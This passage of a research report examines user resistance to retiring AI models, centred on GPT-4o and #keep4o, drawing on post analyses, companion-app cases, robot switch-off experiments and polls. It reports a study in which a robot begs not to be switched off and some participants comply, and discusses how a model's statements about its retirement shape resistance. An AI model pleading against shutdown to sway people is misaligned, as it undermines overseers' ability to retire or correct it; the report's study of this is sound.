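Some people want old weights for purely practical reasons. Erik, in *A Case for Open-Sourcing o4-mini*, argues that robots need a reasoning model that runs on the device, and that o4-mini could be that model. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) lists customers' fine-tuned versions among the models due to close. With the original weights, a business that had fine-tuned a model could repeat the fine-tuning on its own servers.

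For GPT-4o's admirers, the main attraction is continuity, since nobody could change or withdraw a copy they ran themselves. Most of them probably couldn't run one at home, though. OpenAI has never published GPT-4o's size, but Damore's petition puts it at roughly 200 to 500 billion weights. OpenAI compressed most of the weights in its own open models to 4.25 bits each. At that rate, the higher estimate gives

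$$\frac{500 \times 10^9 \times 4.25 \text{ bits}}{8 \text{ bits per byte}} \approx 266 \text{ gigabytes}.$$

The lower estimate gives about 106 gigabytes. GPT-4o would therefore need between two and four chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, plus memory for the conversation. Most people would have to rent these chips or subscribe to a hosting company, which could also close. If it did, they could move the same model to another host, which GPT-4o's users can't do now.

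The weights also contain no record of a person's conversations with their companion. ChatGPT stored users' chats and saved memories separately, so restoring a familiar companion would also require an export of that data. *Open Source GPT-4o Petition* (Damore, 2026), an update posted the day after the retirement, includes users' complaints about missing download emails and corrupt files. Damore's own export shrank from 1.76 gigabytes to 546 megabytes over two weeks in 2025. Damore describes this as the erasure of 69% of "relational memory", but OpenAI could also have changed the format or left out images.

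Damore offers free instructions for setting up a much smaller open model to imitate GPT-4o. The imitation may comfort some people, but it doesn't preserve GPT-4o, because it runs on different weights.

BlueBeba's remaining argument is that OpenAI would pay nothing to serve a model whose weights it had published. This is largely right, because OpenAI would still save the chips, which is the reason it gives for retiring old models. But the company would need to test the model for dangers that matter only once the weights are public, and pay lawyers to review the license. That work could take researchers away from new models for weeks.

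### The case against release

Families have sued OpenAI over deaths and other harm that they attribute to GPT-4o. The courts may reject their claims, but releasing the model's weights while the cases are pending would be hard to defend. Some petitions also praise the model for the uses that most worry its critics. Damore quotes a user who says GPT-4o managed their depression and panic attacks when a psychologist could not. The Tech Justice Law Project, which helped bring the first lawsuits against Character.AI, has campaigned against chatbots that act as unlicensed therapists.

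When OpenAI serves a model, it can add protections such as checking users' ages, watching for signs of a crisis and routing a message to a safer model. These protections are not part of the weights, so people running their own copies would have to add them. Many campaigners would leave them out on purpose, because they blame the safety router for spoiling GPT-4o, and the #keep4o movement wants the released model to be "uncensored".

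Training makes a model refuse some requests, but once its weights are public, other people can train it further. Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI named hostile fine-tuning by outsiders among the risks the company was examining before it published its open models (The Decoder). With GPT-4o, the obvious danger is that the developer of a companion app would train the model to be even more flattering and harder to leave, then charge for it. The non-commercial license that *Save GPT-4o* proposes would forbid this, unlike Apache 2.0, but OpenAI would have to find and sue offenders.

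Trade secrets are another obstacle. BlueBeba's comparison with a dish and its recipe is only partly right, because nobody can run the weights without knowing the network's architecture. Publication would therefore reveal GPT-4o's size and design to competitors, who could also study the weights for signs of how OpenAI trained it. When OpenAI published its open models in 2025, it kept the architecture and training methods of its most advanced models secret (Fortune, 2025). These secrets lose value as competitors catch up, so this objection should weaken each year. Releasing only the text model would protect more of the secrets.

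Copyright owners might also object. If a court decided that a model contains copies of their work, OpenAI could be liable for distributing those copies to everyone who downloaded it. The company has little reason to risk another lawsuit over a model that no longer earns it much.

### Older models that developers have released

Campaigners often cite Elon Musk's xAI, which released Grok-1, a model with 314 billion weights, under the Apache 2.0 licence in March 2024. The release shows that a company can publish a very large model, but it is a poor precedent for preserving a companion. xAI released the raw version of Grok-1, before training it for conversation, while GPT-4o's admirers want the manner that GPT-4o acquired in later training.

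Grok-2.5 is a closer match because xAI had served it to users before publishing the weights in August 2025. xAI released it under its own license, which has more conditions than Apache 2.0. There is no sign that attached users campaigned for the release of either model, so xAI's releases show that a company can publish its weights, but not that public pressure can lead it to do so.

OpenAI has released the weights of new models but, as far as is known, not those of any model it had retired from ChatGPT. In a Reddit session in early 2025, Altman said he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it wasn't the highest priority (Willison). That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models it had built for open release. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* presents open models as a form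 of American soft power, because governments and businesses that adopt them also choose American technology.

An October 2022 email from Altman to OpenAI's board suggests a more competitive motive. In it, he said he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new competitors to raise money. Willison (2026) reproduces the email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

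GPT-4o would serve neither purpose well in late 2026, because anyone who wants a capable open model can already download a better one. OpenAI would gain some goodwill, mostly from people who have already stopped paying for ChatGPT, and would take on permanent legal risks. A promise not to delete the weights involves far less risk, so it is the demand campaigners have the best chance of winning.

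## What users' posts ask for

Everyone who signs a petition endorses the same text, so signature counts can't show which demand mattered most to each signer. In social media posts, people choose their own words. Several researchers have counted what users wrote when they lost GPT-4o, and the largest count groups the posts by what users asked OpenAI to do.

### Eight months of #keep4o

Wu collected 61,846 public posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, in 38 languages, and were dated from August 1, 2025, to March 31, 2026. That period covers both removals of GPT-4o from ChatGPT and the dispute over OpenAI's safety router. Wu left out replies and reposts so that each post would make sense by itself.

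GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model the posts were about, classified them using Wu's written rules. It set aside 4,427 posts that were unintelligible on their own, such as strings of hashtags. It found an explicit claim (a request, objection or criticism about how OpenAI ought to behave) in 27,560 of the remaining 57,419 posts, or 48%. A post could contain several claims, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

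The most common claim, found in 46% of the posts that made one, was that OpenAI owed people something, such as an explanation, proper notice or an apology. Requests to restore or keep access to GPT-4o appeared in 42%, and more than half of these posts also asked for something else. Objections to portrayals of GPT-4o's users as addicted or delusional appeared in 13%. Only about 1% asked for refunds or other compensation.

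Wu's rules probably understate the demand for access. They ignore hashtags and petition titles, but someone who describes a happy memory of the model and adds #keep4o presumably wants to keep it. The rules also don't count urging others to sign a petition or announcing a canceled subscription as a claim.

### Matching the demands to the four forms

Five of Wu's categories have some connection to suspension, retirement, access restriction or weight deletion.

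| What the posts ask for | Share of posts with a claim | Closest form | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 42.14% | Retirement | Counts access through ChatGPT and through the API together |
| Stop or undo interventions in the model's behavior | 20.85% | Access restriction | Includes changes to a model's tone and warnings, which leave access as it was |
| Let users choose their model or refuse a switch | 19.82% | Retirement or access restriction | Covers forced replacement and hidden routing alike |
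| Give fair notice and adequate substitutes | 11.62% | Retirement | Some of these users may accept the retirement and dispute only its terms |
| Preserve the model long term or allow independent use | 3.54% | Weight deletion | Includes open weights, old snapshots in the API and exports of users' chats |

No category corresponds to suspension. GPT-4o's first absence lasted only days, but OpenAI had not presented it as a pause.

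The interventions category only partly matches access restriction. OpenAI's safety router did restrict what people could use GPT-4o for. But the category also includes complaints about censorship, needless warnings and a colder manner, all of which a company can cause by changing a model that remains open to everyone.

The preservation category is even harder to interpret. It includes requests for OpenAI to store the weights securely, requests for only a copy of old conversations, and requests to download the weights, which would end OpenAI's control of the model. By GPT-4o mini's coding, 976 posts fall into this category, so at most that many asked for open weights.

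The number of people who wanted the weights could still be higher. Wu did not count posts that asked for them only through the hashtag #OpenSource4o. Wu also kept at most two claims per post besides access, so a request for the weights could be left out if a post made several other demands. The collection ended in March 2026, four months before the opensource4o coalition asked OpenAI to publish the model.

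Requests for access were about twelve times as common as requests for preservation. Nobody had announced a deletion for users to protest, so this ratio doesn't measure how much they cared about retirement relative to deletion. A hashtag that means "keep 4o" also attracts people who want to keep using the model. OpenAI can bring the model back only if it has kept the weights, so requests for its return depend on preservation even when they don't mention it.

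The reasons people gave are somewhat more informative about attachment. Among posts asking for access, 24.7% cited trust or an emotional relationship with the model, compared with 15.2% of those asking for preservation. Preservation posts more often cited a public benefit (27.1%). Of the posts against interventions, 12.3% mentioned a relationship, while 39.2% said the substitutes were inadequate and 30.5% praised GPT-4o's way of talking. People who feel close to a model thus seem to want to use it again more than they want it archived. But many posts gave no reason, and some people who praised how GPT-4o talked may have felt close to it because of its warmth.

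### How far to trust the counts

Wu has not yet checked whether other coders would find the same claims in the posts. Five language models and one person recoded the reasons in a sample of 200. Their agreement on the six main reasons was respectable, with kappa scores from 0.61 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But identifying claims was a separate task, and these scores don't measure how well GPT-4o mini did it.

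Errors matter most for rare claims. Suppose GPT-4o mini overlooked a request for preservation in just 1% of the posts with a claim that it left out of that category. The true count would then exceed the reported one by

$$\frac{0.01 \times (27{,}560 - 976)}{976} \approx 27\%.$$

The same error rate would raise the count of access requests by only about 1.4%. We can therefore be fairly confident that requests for access far outnumbered requests for preservation, but not that preservation's share was close to 3.54%.

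The percentages also describe posts, and some people post far more than others. The accounts Wu studied averaged almost ten posts each. If a few hundred enthusiasts wrote most of the posts, their priorities would dominate the results.

### The first week in English

Lai studied a much shorter period, August 6 to 14, 2025, during which OpenAI removed GPT-4o and agreed to bring it back. The sample is 1,482 English posts with the same hashtag, from 381 accounts. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained.

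Lai counted expressions of practical dependence on GPT-4o in about 13% of the posts, attachment to it as a companion in 27%, and both in 6%. One user called the model a partner in a creative business and described losing it without notice as a huge blow. Another had named it Rui and wrote that without 4o, "he's not Rui". Almost three in five posts fit none of the ten themes.

Practical dependence may account for less than 13% of posts. Only 55 posts, under 4%, fell under productivity and automation, and one was about relying on the model for decisions. To reach 13%, or 192 posts, Lai must have included most of the 143 posts under "personal relevance", which is about feeling respected and understood. Companionship's share could also be higher than 27%. Lai's codebook lists treating the model as more than a tool among the relationship themes, but 489 posts did so, and the 402 posts behind the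 27% cannot include them all. Either correction would widen companionship's lead over work.

That lead may be specific to the hashtag, since users who missed o3 or another removed model had little reason to write #keep4o.

### Lost choice and the language of rights

Lai also tested whether posts about losing a choice were more likely to include protest, as reactance theory predicts. A program searched the posts for phrases about losing a choice, such as "no option" or "forced". It also searched for protests that appealed to rights, such as consent and user control, and protests that expressed grief or betrayal.

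Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% appealed to rights, compared with 14.9% of the others, a ratio of 1.85 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.68). Grief was also more common in these posts (19.3% against 13.4%), but that difference could be due to chance. Lai concludes that losing a choice turned private grievances into a collective argument about rights.

The evidence linking loss of choice to appeals to rights is thin. The published percentages imply that about 83 posts mentioned a loss of choice. Of these, 31 used coercive words such as "forced", and 16 of those 31 appealed to rights. Of the other 52 or so, 7 (13%) appealed to rights, slightly less than the share among posts that didn't mention choice at all. Lai calls the result for the 31 posts suggestive, but the overall difference between posts that mentioned a loss of choice and posts that didn't also depends on those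 31.

The search terms may have produced part of the link. Lai says the lists of phrases don't overlap, but the examples for coercion include "removed without consent" and those for rights include "consent", so one phrase could count as both. The program also found only about a tenth of the posts that human readers thought described a loss of choice, and most of the others ended up in the comparison group. The two researchers had labeled every post by hand for both lost choice and appeals to rights, and a comparison based on their labels would be more convincing.

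If Lai is right, how a company withdraws a model may affect protest as much as the form of shutdown it chooses. Letting users switch when they are ready could prevent some of the anger about rights, though it would help grieving users less.

### Japanese and English posts compared

Lai may have missed some of the attachment by including only English posts. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from August 8 and 9, more than 90% of them from X. Naito classified 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones as expressing emotional attachment. The odds that a post expressed attachment were 5.88 times as high in Japanese, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.86 to 12.09. English speakers more often joked, insulted the company or criticized its decisions.

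The coders were Naito and GPT-5. Naito reports a kappa of 0.82 but also says that the two disagreed on 18% of the posts. Both can't be right. Kappa compares the share of posts on which the coders agreed, $p_o$, with the share on which they would have agreed by chance, $p_e$. Given how common Naito's six categories were, $p_e$ should be about 0.40, so

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} \approx \frac{0.82 - 0.40}{1 - 0.40} = 0.70.$$

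Naito may have reported the simple rate of agreement as kappa. An agreement of 0.70 is still decent, but Naito settled every disagreement alone, and the rules assigned posts with an unclear emotional tone to the more emotional category. Such posts were more common in Japanese, so this rule would have widened the gap, but the gap is so large that the rule probably doesn't account for all of it.

Naito attributes the difference to culture, arguing that Japanese users see themselves more in terms of their relationships, but the study didn't measure this. Japanese and English speakers may also use X differently, or different kinds of people in each group may have noticed the change in its first two days.

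Naito also argues that once users are attached to a model, companies and regulators have less time to change it. This is close to a theory of obstruction, but the posts aren't enough to test it. They record how people felt about one company's decision, and Naito had no data on how attachment affected later decisions by OpenAI or any regulator.

Estimates of how many posts express attachment vary widely. In Wu's collection, about 15% of the intelligible posts gave trust or a relationship as a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Lai found attachment in 27% of English posts, and Naito found it in 38% of English posts and 78% of Japanese ones. The studies cover different periods and use different definitions, and a post can express affection without giving it as a reason to keep the model, so no single figure describes the protest.

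### Outside the hashtag

A sample of posts found by searching for #keep4o is biased toward people who want to keep GPT-4o. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) avoids this bias by using 668,063 posts written between October 2022 and December 2025 in 20 Reddit forums about AI. A language model classified each post that named a single AI system as positive, neutral or negative about that system.

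After GPT-5's release in August 2025, the share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose by 10.3 percentage points, the largest increase for any of the company's major releases after ChatGPT's debut. Complaints about removed features, forced upgrades and worse performance became more common. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 that November, the negative share fell by 4.3 points. The anger in August therefore extended beyond people who used the protest hashtag, and some of it faded within months.

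But users can get this angry without being attached to an old model. The negative share rose by 16 points after DeepSeek released its R1 model, mostly because new users met errors and overloaded servers. It rose by 6.4 points after Anthropic released Claude 4.1, when users were complaining about a fault and new weekly limits. Rahimzadeh and colleagues warn that Reddit users are probably more technically minded than most people, and that AI may have written some of the posts.

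Some attached users tried to save their companions themselves. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) analyzed 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, which had more than 27,000 members. About 17% of the posts were about coping with model updates and loss. Members advised one another to have a companion describe its own style, which one member called its "voice DNA", then save the description and paste it into ChatGPT's settings whenever the personality drifted.

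Not all of these users believed, as Lai's protesters seemed to, that their companion existed only in one model. Someone who can move a companion to a new model has less reason to fight the old model's retirement. The posts don't show how well the technique worked, and Reddit supplied only the forum's most popular posts, so less popular accounts of failure may be missing.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a rare study comparing Reddit posts about two forms of stopping. Users showed stronger signs of loss after Replika removed erotic roleplay, an access restriction, than after OpenAI switched ChatGPT to GPT-5. Replika's users may have been more attached to begin with, because Replika sells companionship and ChatGPT is a general assistant.

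### Why posts don't measure obstruction

The #keep4o posts record what active campaigners chose to say in public. They leave out users who disliked the retirement but said nothing, and users who preferred GPT-5. Wu's 6,270 accounts would equal about 6% of the roughly 100,000 people who, by one press estimate, still chose GPT-4o each day in early 2026, even if each account belonged to a different GPT-4o user. The other 94% may have been indifferent, or equally upset but unwilling to write about it.

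A few active accounts can also make a group of users look larger than it is. In Lai's sample, the ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts, while more than half the accounts posted once. Lai acknowledges that some people may also have exaggerated their grief or anger because they were writing for an audience.

Posting takes little effort, so it doesn't show how much someone would give up to keep a model. A user might demand GPT-4o's return every day and still pay for ChatGPT, while another might cancel without posting, which would cost OpenAI more. Only OpenAI could check how many posters later canceled, and only for those it could identify. Posts also don't show how many people moved elsewhere. Alternatives to GPT-4o were the main subject of 2.3% of the intelligible posts in Wu's collection, but people who had switched may be missing from it, as they may be from Lai's sample.

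Almost half of the replies in Lai's sample were addressed to Sam Altman or OpenAI, so the company could hardly have missed them. OpenAI agreed to restore GPT-4o within about a day of removing it, but Lai's sample continues for almost a week after that. The later posts can't have caused the decision, though they may have discouraged OpenAI from reversing it.

The number of posts is also a poor guide to what the company did. Posting in Wu's collection was higher around GPT-4o's final retirement in February 2026, when it peaked and OpenAI kept to its planned date, than in August 2025, when OpenAI gave in to users. The August count may be lower partly because the hashtag was new and many people complained on Reddit instead.

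## Interviews, surveys and experiments on losing an AI or switching it off

The #keep4o posts come only from people who chose to post. A survey can also reach people who would have kept quiet, and an experiment can change one thing at a time to see how people react. Researchers have mostly used these methods to study companion apps and robots rather than general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Pollsters have asked the public more broadly whether AI development should pause.

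### The closure of Soulmate

Jaime Banks, a researcher at Syracuse University's iSchool, surveyed 60 users of Soulmate, an AI companion app, after it shut down in September 2023. The iSchool says thousands of users lost a companion. A few respondents were only disappointed, while others were deeply distraught. The university's *The Rise of AI Companionship* reports that many described the closure as the loss of a person, literally or metaphorically. One wrote, "She is dead along with the family we created."

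According to Lai, who summarizes the study, Soulmate users described the same event variously as deletion, departure or death. How they coped depended on whether they saw the companion as a person, an idea, data, a platform or just a function. Users who thought they could move the companion tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it existed only in Soulmate grieved as they would for a death.

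Users' beliefs about a companion may therefore matter as much as the form of shutdown a company chooses. The closure of Soulmate was a retirement, whether or not the weights were deleted. But a retirement feels as final as a deletion to someone who thinks a companion can live only in one app. Someone who thinks of the companion as a character that any good model could play might get over even the deletion of the weights.

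We can't tell from sixty people out of thousands how common each reaction was, and the most upset may have been the most willing to answer. Banks was studying how people coped, so we also learn little about whether they tried to prevent the closure.

### Replika's lost feature

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. According to De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, the company responded by tightening its age checks and removing erotic role-play worldwide, even for adults who had paid for it. Companions that had previously taken part now replied, "let's change the subject". On March 24, the company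 let people who had joined before February 1 go back to the earlier version.

This is probably the clearest case of attached users getting a company to reverse an access restriction. De Freitas and colleagues describe the restoration as a response to users' distress. Money may also have mattered, since Reddit posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 in the month before the change to 321 in the weeks after. The company was also freer to lift its restriction than Anthropic was when the US government ordered it to restrict Fable 5, because the Italian authority's stated concern was children. The company restored the feature only to people who had already had it.

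De Freitas and colleagues analyzed 12,793 posts from Reddit forums about Replika. The daily average rose from 93 posts before the change to 374 after it, and the share of negative posts rose from about 25% to about 38%. They found no similar rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023. Two of the researchers also read 100 posts that software had classified as sad, and judged that 60 linked the sadness to changes in the companion and 40 described its total loss. Some users therefore experienced a restriction on one kind of conversation as the loss of the whole companion, even though it still replied.

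In a separate survey, the researchers asked 120 Replika users to imagine that their companion "ceases to exist" and they could never interact with it again. Participants answered the same questions about a pet and several products. On a 100-point scale, they rated how much they expected to mourn at 64 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favorite brand. They expected to be about as disappointed to lose a favorite app as to lose Replika, but to mourn the app less. So disappointment and mourning seem to be different reactions, and a company that counts complaints may not be able to tell them apart.

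These participants came from Replika's official Reddit and Discord communities, where the company's chief executive helped post the survey, so they were probably more devoted than most users. The scenario fits both permanent retirement and deletion, since users lose the companion forever in either case.

### Whether a way back helps

De Freitas and colleagues then ran an experiment that comes closer to comparing forms of shutdown. They asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. In one group, the companion turned cold and rejected attempts to spend time together, while in the other it stayed the same. Half of each group also read that the company would let users return to the original companion. The table gives the average mourning score out of 100.

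| | No way back | Users can return to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |
| Companion stays the same | 8.5 | 16.2 |

When an update turned the companion cold, the option to return to the old version reduced expected mourning by almost a quarter. The researchers attribute this to identity, since people with that option were less likely to feel that the update had replaced their companion with someone else. But the option did not remove that feeling, and these participants still expected to mourn far more than those whose companion had not changed.

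When people's AI companion had not changed, giving them the option to return to an earlier version made them expect to mourn more. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the option may have made them suspect a hidden difference between the versions. A company that reassures users about a change they haven't noticed could worry them in the same way.

The main result may not contradict the prediction that hope of reversal increases resistance, because the participants rated their grief, and someone who grieves less may still campaign. The participants could also use the option themselves, immediately, whereas only the company can bring back a retired model whose weights it has stored, and it may never do so.

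*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) examines how relationships with AI companions end. It argues that an ending becomes traumatic when companies cut users off without helping them through the change or letting them end the relationship on their own terms, but isn't harmful in itself. According to *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a summary of the research posted on OpenAI's developer forum, people who don't know whether a companion is really gone can suffer "ambiguous loss" and keep trying to recover it. The researchers recommend that companies say plainly whether a change is permanent and give users a chance to say goodbye.

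A button that restores the old version may calm users, while a vague hint that the model might return may keep them waiting and campaigning. Nobody seems to have compared the two.

### Whether a good replacement helps

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it said that its newer models had the warmth users had asked for. Keeman and Keeman's results seem to support this claim. They found nearly identical empathy scores for GPT-4o and two newer models, and the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = .115). In the eight scripts about mental health, the difference was small but significant, and GPT-4o scored lowest, with 8.80 out of 10 against 8.92 for o4-mini and 8.91 for GPT-5-mini.

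Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o's successors, even if just as empathetic, seemed cold because GPT-4o was less consistent and people remember a few strikingly perceptive replies better than many good ones. The data give this idea little support, since o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more than GPT-4o's, yet o4-mini had no comparable following. The researchers reply that few people talked to o4-mini in the way they talked to GPT-4o. That is possible, but it would also explain GPT-4o's popularity without any difference in consistency.

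They also suggest that people can experience a model's caution as care. GPT-4o reliably told people to consult a doctor instead of giving risky advice. In the script about panic attacks, its advice scored 9.68 for safety, compared with 7.64 for GPT-5-mini's.

The scores can show whether a newer model answers a stranger kindly, but not whether it can replace a companion that someone has known for a year. Each conversation ran to only ten messages and began without any shared history. A non-significant result also doesn't prove that two models are equal, especially when nearly all the scores are close to 9 out of 10 and no person checked them. GPT-5-mini was the small model that free users got, not the GPT-5.2 that OpenAI offered to subscribers in February 2026.

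A further experiment by De Freitas and colleagues suggests that improving a companion won't by itself prevent mourning. They asked 302 companion users to imagine either no change or an update that made their companion better at understanding emotion and staying on topic. The expected mourning score was 13.9 with no change and 21.4 with the update. It was 40.0 among those who read that the improved companion could now talk to thousands more people at once and was deeply in love with over 600 of them. Participants in both update groups agreed that the updated companion was technically more capable.

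A blind test would show how much of the attachment to GPT-4o depends on knowing which model is answering. Researchers could have GPT-4o's admirers use both it and a successor, with the same memories and settings but the names hidden, and ask after a few weeks which they preferred. If they couldn't tell the models apart, a company might reduce some attachment to the old model by moving users' memories and settings to the new one. If they still chose GPT-4o, the company would need to reproduce whatever they were responding to in the successor.

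### Switching off a robot that objects

Robot experiments let researchers observe what people do when they can switch the robot off themselves. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Participants planned a week of activities with it and answered its questions about their preferences, while an experimenter secretly controlled the conversation. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept strictly to the task with the others.

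The experimenter then announced over a loudspeaker that saving the data would take a while and said, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." The robot begged about half the participants not to switch it off and said it was scared that it would not "brighten up again".

Of the 43 participants who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 who heard no plea. Those who switched it off waited about 10 seconds on average after a plea and about 5 seconds without one. The robot's friendliness did not significantly affect whether people switched it off, but those who had met the friendly version liked it more and, partly for that reason, found the situation more stressful.

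People gave mixed reasons for leaving the robot on. Some felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next, were afraid of doing something wrong, or pointed out that they had a choice. At most 13 people refused out of sympathy, while 30 switched the robot off after it begged them not to.

If a plea at the moment of shutdown influences people more than ten minutes of friendly conversation, then a model's statements about its retirement may affect how much users resist it. Claude Opus 3 wrote in its retirement interview that it was "at peace", which presumably made its retirement easier to accept than a plea for its life would have.

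The experiment is weak evidence about politics, though. The participants lost nothing by leaving the robot on, and doing so harmed nobody. They had known it for ten minutes, nobody told them that it was dangerous, and they could decide alone. Users who want to save a chatbot have to persuade a company to keep paying for it, perhaps despite evidence that it has hurt someone. The robot would also work again when someone switched it back on, so switching it off was at most a suspension.

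People may give in when someone in charge tells them to harm a robot. Horstmann and colleagues describe earlier studies by Christoph Bartneck and others in which every participant followed instructions to smash a small robot with a hammer, or to give a robot what looked like the strongest electric shock. The participants who gave the shocks were uncomfortable and felt compassion for the robot. In another of these studies, people hesitated about three times as long before switching off a robot that had been agreeable or intelligent during a game.

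How a machine stops can also affect what people think has happened to it. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, asked 40 students to sort screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm seemed to watch, and then to switch it off. For half of them, all the motors cut out at once, as they normally do, while for the others the arm slowly folded in on itself first. Most who saw the sudden stop said something like the robot "died", while most who saw the slow one said it "went to sleep". Students who saw the slow stop also liked the robot more.

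The robot and its final state were the same in both groups, so the difference came from how it was stopped. A company might get a similar effect by announcing that it is putting a model into storage instead of shutting it down. But results for robots may not carry over to chatbots. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025), a paper on the desire to punish AI, cites evidence that people blame and punish robots differently from AI that has no body.

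### Polls on pausing AI

Several polls in September and October 2026 asked about slowing or stopping the development of AI, a subject that had been in the news all month.

| Poll | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico, September 13–15 | 2,064 US adults | 48% would pause development and 31% would continue it |
| The same poll in six countries | More than 2,000 people in each | 45% to 51% would pause and 31% to 40% would continue |
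| YouGov for CBS News, September 16–18 | 2,051 US adults | Most would slow AI down, and very few would stop it completely |
| AP-NORC, published in October | US adults | 64% call AI's development "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" |

The US figures from Public First come from The Blaze's *Poll: Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), and the international ranges come from Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. The other results appear in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* and Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The questions differ too much for us to combine the answers. Someone who thinks development is too fast may still oppose a pause. CBS News also found that most Americans want their country to develop AI faster than China does.

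None of these polls covered taking away a model that people already use. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, the Public First poll's option to pause started from the view that AI is already good enough. A devoted user of GPT-4o could agree with that, because a pause in developing new models would take nothing away from them and might give companies less reason to retire old ones.

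The polls therefore suggest that companies would meet little public resistance to pausing work on models that nobody has used yet, as OpenAI did several times in 2026. They don't show that the public would support retiring or deleting a popular chatbot, or that attached users' views differ from everyone else's. Pollsters would learn more by naming a model, explaining what would happen to it and why, and surveying both users and non-users.

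In an experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers and members of the public imagined working at a technology company in ten years' time and coming to believe that its largest model had subjective experience. Some read that the company had safeguards to make painful experiences less likely, others read that it had none, and the rest read nothing about safeguards. At least 250 members of the public read each version. The experiment did not compare ways of shutting the model down.

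### The missing experiment

No known study compares suspension, retirement, access restriction and deletion of the same model. Replika and Soulmate users lost different things, and the apps were run by different companies, so a difference in their grief could come from the app, the users or the type of shutdown. De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment that varied whether users could go back, but the companion in it changed its behavior and remained in service.

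A direct test would recruit regular users of one chatbot, measure how attached they are, and randomly assign them to read one of five announcements. Each would name the model they use, give the same reason and notice, and offer the same replacement. All participants would lose access on the same day.

| Group | What the announcement adds |
|---|---|
| Suspension | The company expects to bring the model back |
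| Retirement, weights kept | The retirement is permanent, but the company will store the weights |
| Retirement, nothing about weights | The retirement is permanent |
| Access restriction | Approved organizations can go on using the model |
| Weight deletion | The retirement is permanent, and the company will destroy every copy of the weights |

Comparing deletion with retirement in which the company keeps the weights would isolate the effect of destroying them, because people lose access in both cases. Comparing the two retirement groups would test the prediction that a promise to keep the weights lowers resistance. Comparing access restriction with the retirement that doesn't mention weights would show whether people mind more when someone else can still use the model.

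Asking people how angry they feel would not be enough, because anger costs them nothing. Researchers could give each participant a small payment and let them donate part of it to a campaign to save the model, or offer them help to cancel their subscription. Suppose 20% of one group would donate and 30% of another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level, each group would need about

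$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.7)}{(0.3 - 0.2)^2} \approx 290$$

people, or 1,450 in all. Comparing attached users with others would take more, and strongly attached users may be hard to find. The study should also include people who say the model harmed them or their families. *Till I can get my satisfaction* calls for research into whether punishing an AI would satisfy victims, and some of them may want the weights destroyed.

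People may react differently to an imagined loss than to a real one, but researchers could hardly tell people falsely that a company was about to delete their companion. A company could run a smaller experiment during a real retirement without deceiving anyone. Anthropic, for example, keeps the weights of its retired models. It could mention this in the retirement notice to a random half of a model's users, then compare how many in each half complain, cancel or switch early. Some of the other half would know that the weights are kept anyway, which would make any effect look smaller than it is.

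Such an experiment still couldn't show when users' objections change a company's decision. For that, researchers would need companies' records of how they decided, including records of shutdowns the companies planned but dropped before announcing them.
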